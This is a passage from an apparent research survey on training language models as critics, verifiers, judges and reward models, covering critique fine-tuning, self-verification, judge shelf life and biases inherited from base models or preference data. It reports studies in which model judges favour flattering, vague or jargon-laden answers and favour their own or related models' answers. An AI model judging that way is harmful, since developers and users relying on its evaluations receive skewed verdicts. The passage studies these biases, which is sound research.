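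A decisive test would have each model judge its own right and wrong answers to problems that the original and fine-tuned models solve equally often. Researchers would measure sensitivity (d′), or how well a model tells right answers from wrong ones, in the original model under every available prompt and role, then in the fine-tuned model with no prompt. If the original matched the fine-tuned model under any of these conditions, the training probably led the model to use an ability it already had. If the fine-tuned model caught errors that the original missed under all of them, without rejecting more right answers, it would have learned something new about checking.

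## What models learn from being trained on critiques

In critique data, a model examines an existing answer, whereas in reasoning traces it corrects its own work as it goes. A typical critique example contains the answer, a verdict, an explanation of what is wrong and often a corrected version. If a model improves after training on such examples, any of these parts could be the cause. Most studies also test the trained model only on problem-solving, not on judging or critiquing.

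### Writing critiques instead of answers

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained base models to critique answers instead of imitating correct ones. They took 50,000 questions with answers, mostly in mathematics, from WebInstruct, a dataset of material from educational and quiz websites. Other language models had extracted and polished the answers, and nobody had checked them. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer and judged about 56% correct. During training, the models read the question and the answer and learned to predict the critique. In the tests, they received only a question and answered it directly.

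For comparison, the researchers trained models to imitate 50,000 answers of three kinds: the original answers, answers GPT-4o had judged correct, and answers GPT-4o had written. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Before training | Best result from imitating answers | Training on critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
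| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 38.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

Training on critiques beat the best results from imitating answers by 3.5 to 10.4 percentage points, partly because imitation worked badly. Imitating the original answers lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average score to 20.2%, and even imitating GPT-4o's answers left it at 36.8%, slightly below its average before training. The advantage of critiques was also smaller when the answers were better. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on critiques beat imitating the original answers by 22 points with data from WebInstruct, but by only 5.9 with data from NuminaMath, a cleaner dataset.

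Further tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B varied the training data. Critiques of the model's own answers, instead of WebInstruct's, gave an average score of 55.1%, close to the original 57.1%. When the smaller GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques, the average fell to 52.0%. The quality of the critic therefore seems to matter more than whose answers it critiques. Shorter critiques, similar in length to ordinary answers, still gave 55.2%, so length does not explain the benefit. Training also worked with imperfect critiques. Wang and colleagues inspected 50 of those written by GPT-4o and found inaccuracies in about 20%.

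All of these scores measure problem-solving. The trained model did worse when it critiqued and revised its own answers than when it answered directly, because it missed errors and objected to correct solutions. GPT-4o's critiques could also suggest improvements, so the models may have learned mathematics from the corrections without learning much about finding faults.

### Learning from the refined answer

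Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, used critiques in a different way:

1. The student, which is the model in training, answers a question.
2. A stronger teacher model critiques the answer.
3. The teacher writes a refined answer, taking the critique into account.
4. The student reads the question, its own answer and the critique, and learns to produce the refined answer.

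The student never learns to write a critique. The researchers compared this method with the alternatives using the same 100,000 WebInstruct prompts, the same number of training steps and, for methods that needed a teacher, the same teacher. The teacher was Llama-3.3-70B for the Llama student and S1.1-32B for S1.1-3B, a small reasoning model. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

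| What the student learned to produce | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | S1.1-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| The dataset's answers | 35.5% | 40.1% |
| The teacher's answers | 43.7% | 41.7% |
| The teacher's critiques | 41.5% | 38.9% |
| The teacher's refined answers, given the critiques | 46.9% | 46.1% |

The paper reports an average of 35.4% for the untrained S1.1-3B, but the five scores it lists average 39.7%. Compared with 39.7%, learning to write critiques made this model slightly worse. Learning to write critiques hardly changed Llama, while imitating the teacher's answers improved both models. These results are the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found.

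The starting models probably explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues used base models, while these students already followed instructions, and learning to write critiques may have taught them to respond in the wrong format. Llama's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 76.9% to 55.6% after training on the GPT-4o critiques from the earlier study, but only to 76.1% after training on refined answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with little instruction-following ability to lose, rose from 26.6% to 33.5% when Wang and colleagues trained it on critiques.

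The results also depend on the training data. When Kapusuzoglu and colleagues used questions from MetaMathQA, a mathematics dataset, Llama scored 45.5% after training to write critiques, 43.4% after imitating the teacher, and 47.0% after training on refined answers. The gap between critiques and refined answers was also small on Qwen2.5-Math-7B when both methods had strong teachers. Refined answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave 50.4%, while the earlier study's released model, trained on GPT-4o's critiques, scored 48.9%. With the weaker S1.1-32B as the teacher for both, refined answers gave 49.0% and critiques 42.2%, again calculated from the individual scores because the printed average of 46.9% does not match them.

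A refined answer might help simply because it is better. The researchers tested whether the critique itself mattered by changing only the critique in the prompt and keeping the students' answers and the refined answers the same on about 10,000 problems. They trained each version three times.

| Critique in the training prompt | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the student's actual error | 55.5% | 31.7% | 12.2% |
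| The same generic sentence every time | 54.0% | 26.7% | 7.8% |
| Taken from an unrelated problem | 53.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |

The students evidently used the content of the critiques, since relevant critiques worked best and irrelevant ones did worse than a generic sentence. But relevant critiques were only slightly better than the generic sentence. The difference was two questions out of 40 on AMC23 and about one out of 30 on AIME 2024. On MATH-500, the generic sentence did nearly as well, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the refined answers.

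In a further test, removing the critique altogether reportedly reduced accuracy on AMC23 by up to 114%. Accuracy cannot fall by more than 100%, so the figure probably means that the version with critiques scored 114% higher. For example, scores of 37.5% with critiques and 17.5% without would produce that figure.

Critiques of correct answers also helped. In five training runs with 25,000 examples each, the average score was highest when half of the students' answers were correct, at 39.9%, compared with 38.6% when all were correct and 36.8% when all were wrong. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to distinguish sound reasoning from unsound. That is plausible, but the tests measured only the model's own solutions.

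### Explanations and corrections for agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a website or changing a booking. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used agents to separate the explanation in a critique from the correction. They tested four models on customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, and on WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must buy a suitable product.

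Each student model attempted the training tasks, and a critic, Gemma 4 31B, reviewed every action. When an action was wrong, the critic explained the mistake and gave the action the student should have taken. The critic had information the student lacked, such as the reference actions and the criteria for success. The researchers then trained copies of each student on different parts of the feedback. The table gives simple averages over the four models and two sets of tasks.

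| What the student learned to produce after a mistake | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No further training | 42.8% |
| The corrected action, with the mistake removed from the text | 51.2% |
| The corrected action, with the mistake left in | 52.5% |
| The explanation only | 57.4% |
| The explanation, then the corrected action | 59.5% |

Leaving the mistake in the text made little difference on average, which suggests that showing a model its own errors is not enough. The explanation helped more than the correction in all eight comparisons. The difference averaged 5.0 points, or 3.1 without Nemotron 3 Nano 4B on WebShop, where the explanation added 17.7 points.

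Explanations and corrections partly overlap, however. A critique such as "you cancelled the booking before checking the fare rules" almost states the right action. Critiques are also usually longer than actions, and the training loss adds up the error on every token, so the explanations may have had more influence simply because they contained more text to learn. A control with irrelevant explanations of the same length would help rule this out.

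The students did not critique anything during the tests, so it is unknown whether they also became better critics.

### What the critic knew

Zeng and colleagues then tested what made the critic's feedback useful by varying whether the critic had the task information and whether its instructions described the kinds of mistakes to look for. The results below are for the customer-service tasks.

| What the critic received | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
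|---|---|---|---|
| Task information and detailed instructions | 46.6% | 52.1% | 60.3% |
| Task information and minimal instructions | 40.1% | 50.0% | 60.7% |
| Detailed instructions only | 34.2% | 44.7% | 57.7% |
| Minimal instructions only | 32.9% | 43.3% | 57.2% |

Removing the task information while keeping the detailed instructions lowered success by an average of 7.5 percentage points. Simplifying the instructions while keeping the task information lowered it by an average of 2.7 points, and most of that drop came from the weakest model. Much of a critique's value therefore comes from what the critic knows about the right outcome. This fits what Sun and colleagues found earlier, that a judge becomes far more accurate when its prompt contains the correct answer.

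The two Gemma students scored lower after training on critiques made without the task information than after training only on corrected actions made with it. The corrected actions had brought them to 35.9% and 49.7%. Nemotron, however, scored higher even with uninformed critiques (57.7%) than with informed corrections (52.1%).

The test does not isolate the effect of the explanations, because the critic reviewed the actions again under each condition. Without the task information, it may have flagged the wrong actions, suggested worse replacements and explained the mistakes badly.

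Gemma 4 31B also critiqued its own attempts, so the critic was no stronger than the student. Training on the feedback raised its success from 65.1% to 69.4% in customer service and from 53.1% to 61.0% on WebShop. The reference actions and criteria seem to have helped the critic give useful feedback that it could not have worked out as a student. But on WebShop, corrected actions alone raised the score to 59.6%, so the explanations added little there. Self-critique would probably produce smaller gains without reference actions and criteria.

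### Training on verdicts alone

A critique's verdict can also be useful without its explanation. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared RL that rewarded a model for solving problems with RL that rewarded it only for judging its own answers, using three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models.

In the verification runs, the model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program checked them against a reference. The researchers then selected equal numbers of right and wrong answers from a range of problems and had the model judge each one. The model earned a reward when its verdict matched the program's, but not for solving a problem. The runs that trained the model to solve problems lasted 1,000 steps and used the same problems, RL method, batch size of 128, and group size of eight.

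| | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved after training to solve | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Problems solved after training to verify | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Tokens per solution after training to solve | 1,604 | 3,273 | 4,458 |
| Tokens per solution after training to verify | 1,227 | 1,936 | 1,152 |
| Correct verdicts before training | 45.6% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
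| Correct verdicts after training to solve | 46.0% | 55.2% | 68.8% |
| Correct verdicts after training to verify | 62.3% | 65.7% | 69.5% |

The solving scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the verdicts are on solutions by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Models trained to verify solved problems about as well as models trained to solve, and their solutions were shorter. Training to solve left the smallest model's verdicts almost unchanged, made the 3-billion-parameter model's worse, and improved the largest model's by 4.4 points, nearly as much as training to verify did. The largest model is an exception to the paper's conclusion that getting better at solving problems does not make a model better at verifying solutions.

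For the smallest model, matching the version trained to solve was not a very demanding test, because training to solve had improved it only slightly. When the model sampled many answers to each MATH-500 problem and chose the most common, it scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to verify.

A likely reason for the one-sided result is that checking a mathematical answer often involves solving the problem again. A model rewarded for correct verdicts therefore practises both solving the problem and comparing its result with the given answer, while a model rewarded for solutions need not practise the comparison. If this is right, judging and solving use many of the same skills, but judging also requires comparison, which needs separate practice.

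The selection of training examples may have helped too. The researchers excluded problems that the model got wrong on every attempt. Such problems give no learning signal in the runs that trained the model to solve problems, so some of those training steps were partly wasted.

Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter solutions to better checking, which would let the model correct mistakes without going over everything again. RL for solving also tends to make solutions longer, so the models trained to solve may account for part of the difference in length. A test on 1,545 problems, with mistakes planted by GPT-4.1 in partial solutions, gives better evidence of improved checking. The models trained to verify recovered from these mistakes more often than the original models did, while the models trained to solve improved little.

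Some evidence also suggests that the smallest model became better at judging its own answers. After it was trained to verify, using its verdicts to help choose among its MATH-500 answers raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4%. After it was trained to solve, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 53.0%. The verdict scores in the table are plain accuracies, so they can't distinguish a model that got better at telling right answers from wrong ones from a model that only became more or less willing to call an answer correct.

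Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best averages for the smallest and largest models, 22.7% and 40.3% respectively. These results cover only mathematics and models with up to 7 billion parameters, so they may differ for other subjects or larger models.

### How long a trained judge remains useful

A judge trained on answers from today's models may have to grade answers from future ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested whether a judge's skill carries over to newer models' answers. They gave competition mathematics problems to older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of them, and to newer, stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%. They then paired correct and incorrect answers from the same model and trained judges to choose the correct one.

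GPT-4o wrote the training judgments, each with an explanation and a verdict, and the researchers used the known answers to sort them into correct and incorrect ones. They trained some judges by SFT on the correct judgments and others by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the correct judgment more probable relative to the incorrect one. A judge got credit only if it chose the right answer in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows the results of DPO on questions not in the training data.

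| Judge | Training answers | Accuracy on older models' answers | Accuracy on newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | None | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| | Older models' | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| | Newer models' | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Ministral-8B | None | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| | Older models' | 56.4% | 54.9% |
| | Newer models' | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| | Older models' | 39.4% | 33.9% |
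| | Newer models' | 39.6% | 40.9% |

All three judges trained on older models' answers did worse on newer models' answers. The paper treats this as a failure to generalise, but the untrained judges also did worse on the newer answers, so these were probably harder to judge. For Mistral-24B, the drop was 2.7 points before training and 3.2 after. A fairer measure is how much a judge improves on newer models' answers when trained on answers of that kind. The gain was 4.4 points for Mistral-24B, 4.3 for Ministral-8B and 7.0 for Llama. The paper's text gives 7.6 points for Mistral-24B, which does not match its table.

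Even the outdated judges were much better than untrained ones. Training on older answers raised Mistral-24B's accuracy on newer answers by 27 points, so most of what it had learned still applied. On older answers, judges trained on newer answers did nearly as well as, or slightly better than, judges trained on older ones. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, switching between older and newer answers had smaller effects.

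Singh and colleagues also gave the older judges some additional training on newer answers. According to their reported accuracies, this raised Llama's score on the newer answers by 3.3 points and Mistral-24B's by 0.7, but left Ministral-8B's unchanged. Training a judge on newer answers from the start worked better in all three cases.

Changing the questions had a larger effect. When Mistral-24B was trained and tested on older models' answers, it scored 76.6% on new answers to questions from its training data and 68.6% on answers to questions it had not seen. With newer models' answers, the scores were 79.1% and 69.7%. The untrained model's scores on the two sets of questions differed by less than half a point, so the sets were about equally hard. The judge had probably learned the correct results of some training problems, which would help it recognise a right answer even in a new solution.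 A developer who tests a judge on questions from its training data, even with new answers, will therefore overestimate how well it judges answers to new questions.

The incorrect judgments also helped train some models. On older answers to new questions, Mistral-24B scored 47.5% after imitating correct judgments and 68.6% after DPO, which used the same questions and answers but also showed the model incorrect judgments to avoid. Ministral-8B improved from 45.9% to 56.4%. Llama, however, scored 46.1% after imitation and only 39.4% after DPO, but reached 58.5% with both methods together.

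## Where a judge's preferences and biases come from

A competition mathematics problem has one right answer, so a judge's verdict on it is either correct or not. Many requests have several good answers, and a judge that scores one above another is showing a preference. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on both kinds of question. Most of the test requires the model to score one correct response above three incorrect ones. A smaller part, called Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well on Ties, a model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between its scores for "red" and "green" must be no larger than the gap between either score and that of a wrong answer.

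Models with similar overall scores can differ widely on Ties. A Skywork reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B scored 74.7 overall and 67.7 on Ties, while one that Malik and colleagues built on Llama-3.1-70B scored 76.1 overall and 88.3 on Ties. So a fairly accurate judge can still have strong preferences among equally good answers. A preference becomes a bias when it departs from a standard, such as the correct answer or the choice most people would make.

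### Love and freedom

A reward model usually starts out as an ordinary language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the original model's preferences survive training on preference pairs. They pose a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. In earlier work, they had found that a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

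The 2026 study covered ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. It used a dictionary from psychology that sorts words into agency (individual goals, as in "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, as in "love" and "family"). In the main comparison, the models scored the dictionary's nouns on 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for the worst thing.

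The reversal matters because a model that simply scored familiar words highly would rank the same words highly for both questions. In a second dictionary, of moral terms, Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama-based models did, whether the question was about the best thing or the worst, so those differences may have little to do with values.

The preference for agency is also relative. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models averaged 2.33 agency words but still had more communion words, with an average of 3.67.

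### Tracing the difference back to the base models

Christian and colleagues then compared the probabilities that the underlying language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, assigned to 82 of the nouns as answers. Both the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions had the same split between agency and communion, so post-training cannot be the split's only source.

They also compared the models across the whole vocabulary. In theory, reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. This lets researchers treat the difference between any two models as the effect of a hidden reward. If Gemma gives a token probability *p* and Llama gives it *q*, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is proportional to log *q* − log *p*, apart from a constant.

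The trouble is that this difference can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

score = ½ (*p* + *q*) (log *q* − log *p*)

Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 5% of the time and Llama 60% of the time. With natural logarithms, the weighted score is ½ × 0.65 × log 12, or about 0.81. A meaningless token might have a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama. Its unweighted difference is 13.8, far above the 2.5 for "Freedom", but its weighted score is about 0.000007.

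To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the score recovered all ten. When they compared the ordinary instruction-tuned models, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token, at 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, just above the asterisks Gemma uses for bold text. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

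### Identical preference data on different bases

The ten public reward models differed in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and trained both on the same preference pairs, for the same number of passes and with the same settings. They used the Skywork dataset, which had about 77,000 pairs, and samples of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

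With the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. It narrowed as Gemma's model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and Llama's for words such as "families", then stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing. Across the experiments, reducing the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs. More pairs also meant more training steps, so the reduction may not have come from the variety of the examples.

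A third reward model, built on Qwen2.5-3B, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma model did. The gap between it and the Llama model did not shrink during training on Skywork, and remained after training on the largest sample from Unified Feedback. Another team's Gemma and Llama reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs, but that team used a method designed to preserve the underlying model's ability to write, which may also have preserved its preferences.

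These experiments show that the choice of base model affects preferences, but not that the pre-training text is the cause, because changing the base also changes the architecture, size, vocabulary and training recipe. Isolating the text's effect would require two models that differ only in their pre-training data. Christian and colleagues also trained their reward models with LoRA, and full fine-tuning might have removed more of what the models inherited from their base models. Preferences among single words may not carry over to full answers, although the team's earlier work found similar patterns in short phrases.

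The base model also affects a reward model's accuracy. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several base models on two sets of preference data, one from Skywork and one from the Tülu project, separately and together. In mathematics, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 beat those built on Llama models ten times as large, whichever data they used. In other subjects the data mattered more. The Skywork data helped most with safety and with staying on topic, while the Tülu data helped most with factual accuracy.

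Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tülu 3 8B were post-trained from the same pre-trained Llama model, yet the reward models built from them had different strengths. Some of what a judge inherits must therefore come from the instruction data and methods that developers apply before they train it to judge.

### Biases learned from preference pairs

Preference data can also introduce biases. If people tend to choose longer answers because they contain more information, a reward model may learn to reward length even when the extra information is missing. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness.

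These features usually occur together in ordinary answers, so the researchers made pairs that differed mainly in one. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both texts were therefore rewrites, so a judge could not tell them apart by signs of rewriting alone. For a question about exercise, a specific answer might explain how losing fat around the organs lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague version says that exercise helps with weight, health and well-being.

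For each feature, three people compared the answers in each of 100 pairs. The researchers gave the same pairs to four reward models, all trained on Skywork's data, and to three commercial models acting as judges. The models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time on average. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. The reward models were much closer to people on flattery, but the commercial judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

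The reward models chose the list 89.5% of the time, and people chose lists about as often. The models' strong preference for lists was therefore hardly a bias by the standard of human choice.

To look for the source, the researchers examined 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs. When only one of the two answers had list formatting, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. In the constructed pairs, the average correlation between the features and preferences was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so people slightly disliked the features that the model rewarded.

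The imbalance in the training pairs could explain the models' preference for jargon, if training turned a slight tendency into a strong rule. It explains their preference for vagueness less well, because vagueness correlated with human choice about as much in the training pairs as in the constructed pairs, where people seldom shared that preference. Vagueness may accompany something else that the labels favor, such as covering many points, or the preference may have come from the base model.

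The repair experiment gives better evidence that data can change these biases. The researchers selected training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, then used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer, so the answer with the feature always lost. They trained the reward model on these pairs along with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

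| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Average disagreement between the reward models and people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on an earlier version of RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement rose for lists and flattery because the training overcorrected. The models had already chosen lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so training against these features moved them away from people's preferences. The added pairs also gave the models no examples in which a list was the better choice.

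Different training data may also explain why some judges prefer longer responses more than others do. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found that three favored longer responses, while the fourth, a Skywork model, did not. The paper suggests that training caused the difference, but it compared only finished models, so it could not test this.

### Story judges followed through post-training

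Post-training makes a model's writing more predictable, and it might also teach the model to prefer predictable writing when it judges. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this with checkpoints of two 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Each checkpoint wrote very short stories, then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family.

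The researchers showed each judge two stories labelled A and B, followed by an unfinished sentence about which was better or more creative, so that base models could take the same test. They compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token and averaged the results over both display orders. They measured a story's predictability by its average surprise per token, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigned to the token.

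As expected, the models wrote more predictable stories after post-training. OLMo 2's stories were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising to the other family's base model, and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less surprising. But when the question was which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point, according to the best estimates.

Those estimates are imprecise because they come from only ten writing prompts. The data are consistent with OLMo 2's preference for predictable stories having grown by up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most, enough to double the original preference. Each pair also contained stories from two different stages of training, so the researchers could not separate a preference for predictability from a preference for stories from a particular stage.

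Other biases changed more during post-training. When the models judged which of two stories was more creative, swapping the order of the stories changed OLMo 2's probabilities by an average of 15 percentage points before post-training and 37 after. For Zephyr, the figure rose from 15 to 21. The advantage of longer stories also grew. If the researchers used natural logarithms, their fitted values imply that doubling a story's length raised its chance of winning by 0.3 percentage points with OLMo 2's base model and 7 with its final model. For Zephyr, the increase went from 8 points to 14.

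When asked for the better story, however, OLMo 2's judges favoured the shorter one, and this tendency also grew with training. The researchers had cut off stories at 220 tokens, which left some of the longest without an ending, so the judges may have been favouring finished stories.

Before the main test, the researchers checked whether each judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. The table shows the share of 60 pairs in which each judge preferred the real story.

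| Judge | Asked which is better | Asked which is more creative |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 base | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo 2 after supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo 2 after DPO | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo 2 final | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr after supervised fine-tuning | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr after DPO | 98% | 40% |

Most of the trained judges that failed on "creative" answered "A" whichever story came first. Zephyr's fine-tuned judge instead chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". The failure was already there after supervised fine-tuning, so preference pairs were not needed to cause it. The study did not vary the fine-tuning data, so it does not show which examples were responsible.

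The same judges recognised nearly all the real stories when asked which was better, even though a coding error made that prompt read "more better". They could still tell a story from nonsense, but whether they did so depended on a single word in the question.

### Self-preference and real quality

Judges often favour their own answers, which is reasonable if those answers are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether they are, using mathematics, factual and coding questions whose answers could be checked. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. Better solvers preferred their own answers more often, mostly with good reason. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own mathematics answer and only one of the two answers was right, its own was right 96.57% of the time.

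It judged much less accurately when its own answer was wrong. On mathematics problems that it got wrong and the other model got right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time. Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference and found it more often in stronger models, though those models also made fewer mistakes.

Even this may not be favouritism, because a model that gets a problem wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They then measured how much less often the judge chose it than its own. The table shows the results for three judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The middle column of figures is the published total minus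 the published excess.

| Judge | Chance of choosing its own wrong answer | Chance of choosing another model's wrong answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured. About half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant bias. The results were similar when the researchers used only other models' answers that reached the same wrong result as the judge's. But judges differed, and larger Qwen2.5 models still clearly preferred their own mistakes, including on mathematics, although that result rests on only 20 problems for the largest one.

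The two studies also disagree about whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen and colleagues found that writing out more reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias in some models and made it worse in others, including Qwen.

### Training two judges on the same data

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether training data affects self-preference on open-ended requests. They measured self-preference as the share of comparisons a judge awards to its own answers minus the share that a panel of three other models awards to those answers. If a judge gives itself 60% and the panel gives it 50%, the score is 10 percentage points.

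On this measure, pre-trained models already favoured themselves. Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.6 points before post-training, and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.2. But guessing can also produce a high score. If the panel preferred a weak model's answers only 8% of the time, and that model judged by tossing a coin, it would choose its own answers 50% of the time and score 42 points. The large scores of small models and models without post-training may therefore reflect poor judging rather than favouritism.

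The researchers next fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations from the UltraChat dataset. The last column, which the paper does not report, is the sum of the two models' scores.

| Self-preference score, in points | Llama | Qwen | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10.5 | 2.1 | 12.6 |
| After both trained on UltraChat | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Developers' own instruction-tuned versions | 6.1 | 7.6 | 13.7 |

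(The paper's text calls the models in the first row instruction-tuned, but the fine-tuning started from the base models.) The sum of the two scores is more reliable than either score alone. When two models judge each other's answers, the panel's two percentages always add up to 100 and cancel out, so the sum measures how far the judges disagree in their own favour. Two judges that toss coins get a sum of zero. The disagreement fell by about three quarters after training on the same data, while the developers' separately trained versions disagreed as much as the base models did.

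Shared data therefore seems to reduce self-preference. It could make the judges' standards more alike, or it could make their answers more alike and so leave less to disagree about. Having each judge evaluate a fixed set of older answers before and after the training would separate these effects.

### When the judge's relatives supply the training data

A judge can also be biased when it evaluates a model that learned from the judge's own output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer up to 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the fine-tuned copies against one another.

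The leakage score compares two judges on the same student. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the rival teacher judges, the average is 50%. The score is 20%, because 60% is 20% higher than that average. The researchers average this score over both students. Better answers cannot raise the score by themselves, because both judges read the same answers.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
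|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias was large in both pairings that included Gemini and almost absent in the third, so a shared source does not automatically produce it. It grew with the proportion of the teacher's answers in the training data. When students learned by DPO from the teachers' preferences between answers, instead of imitating their answers, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. Students evidently picked up more of what a teacher rewarded as a judge by imitating its answers than by learning from its preferences.

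Part of the judges' bias toward their own students came from the style of the answers. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, and to 9.8% after it removed their formatting. The judges favoured their own students even though they were no better than chance at identifying those students' answers. A small classifier trained for the purpose matched answers to the right student 82.4% of the time.

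A judge may also favour other models from its own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families, with no model judging its own answers. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others is misleading, because some families give better answers. By that method Qwen's judge had a bias of 16 points and Yi's had none, but Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Awuni and colleagues instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers.

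| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

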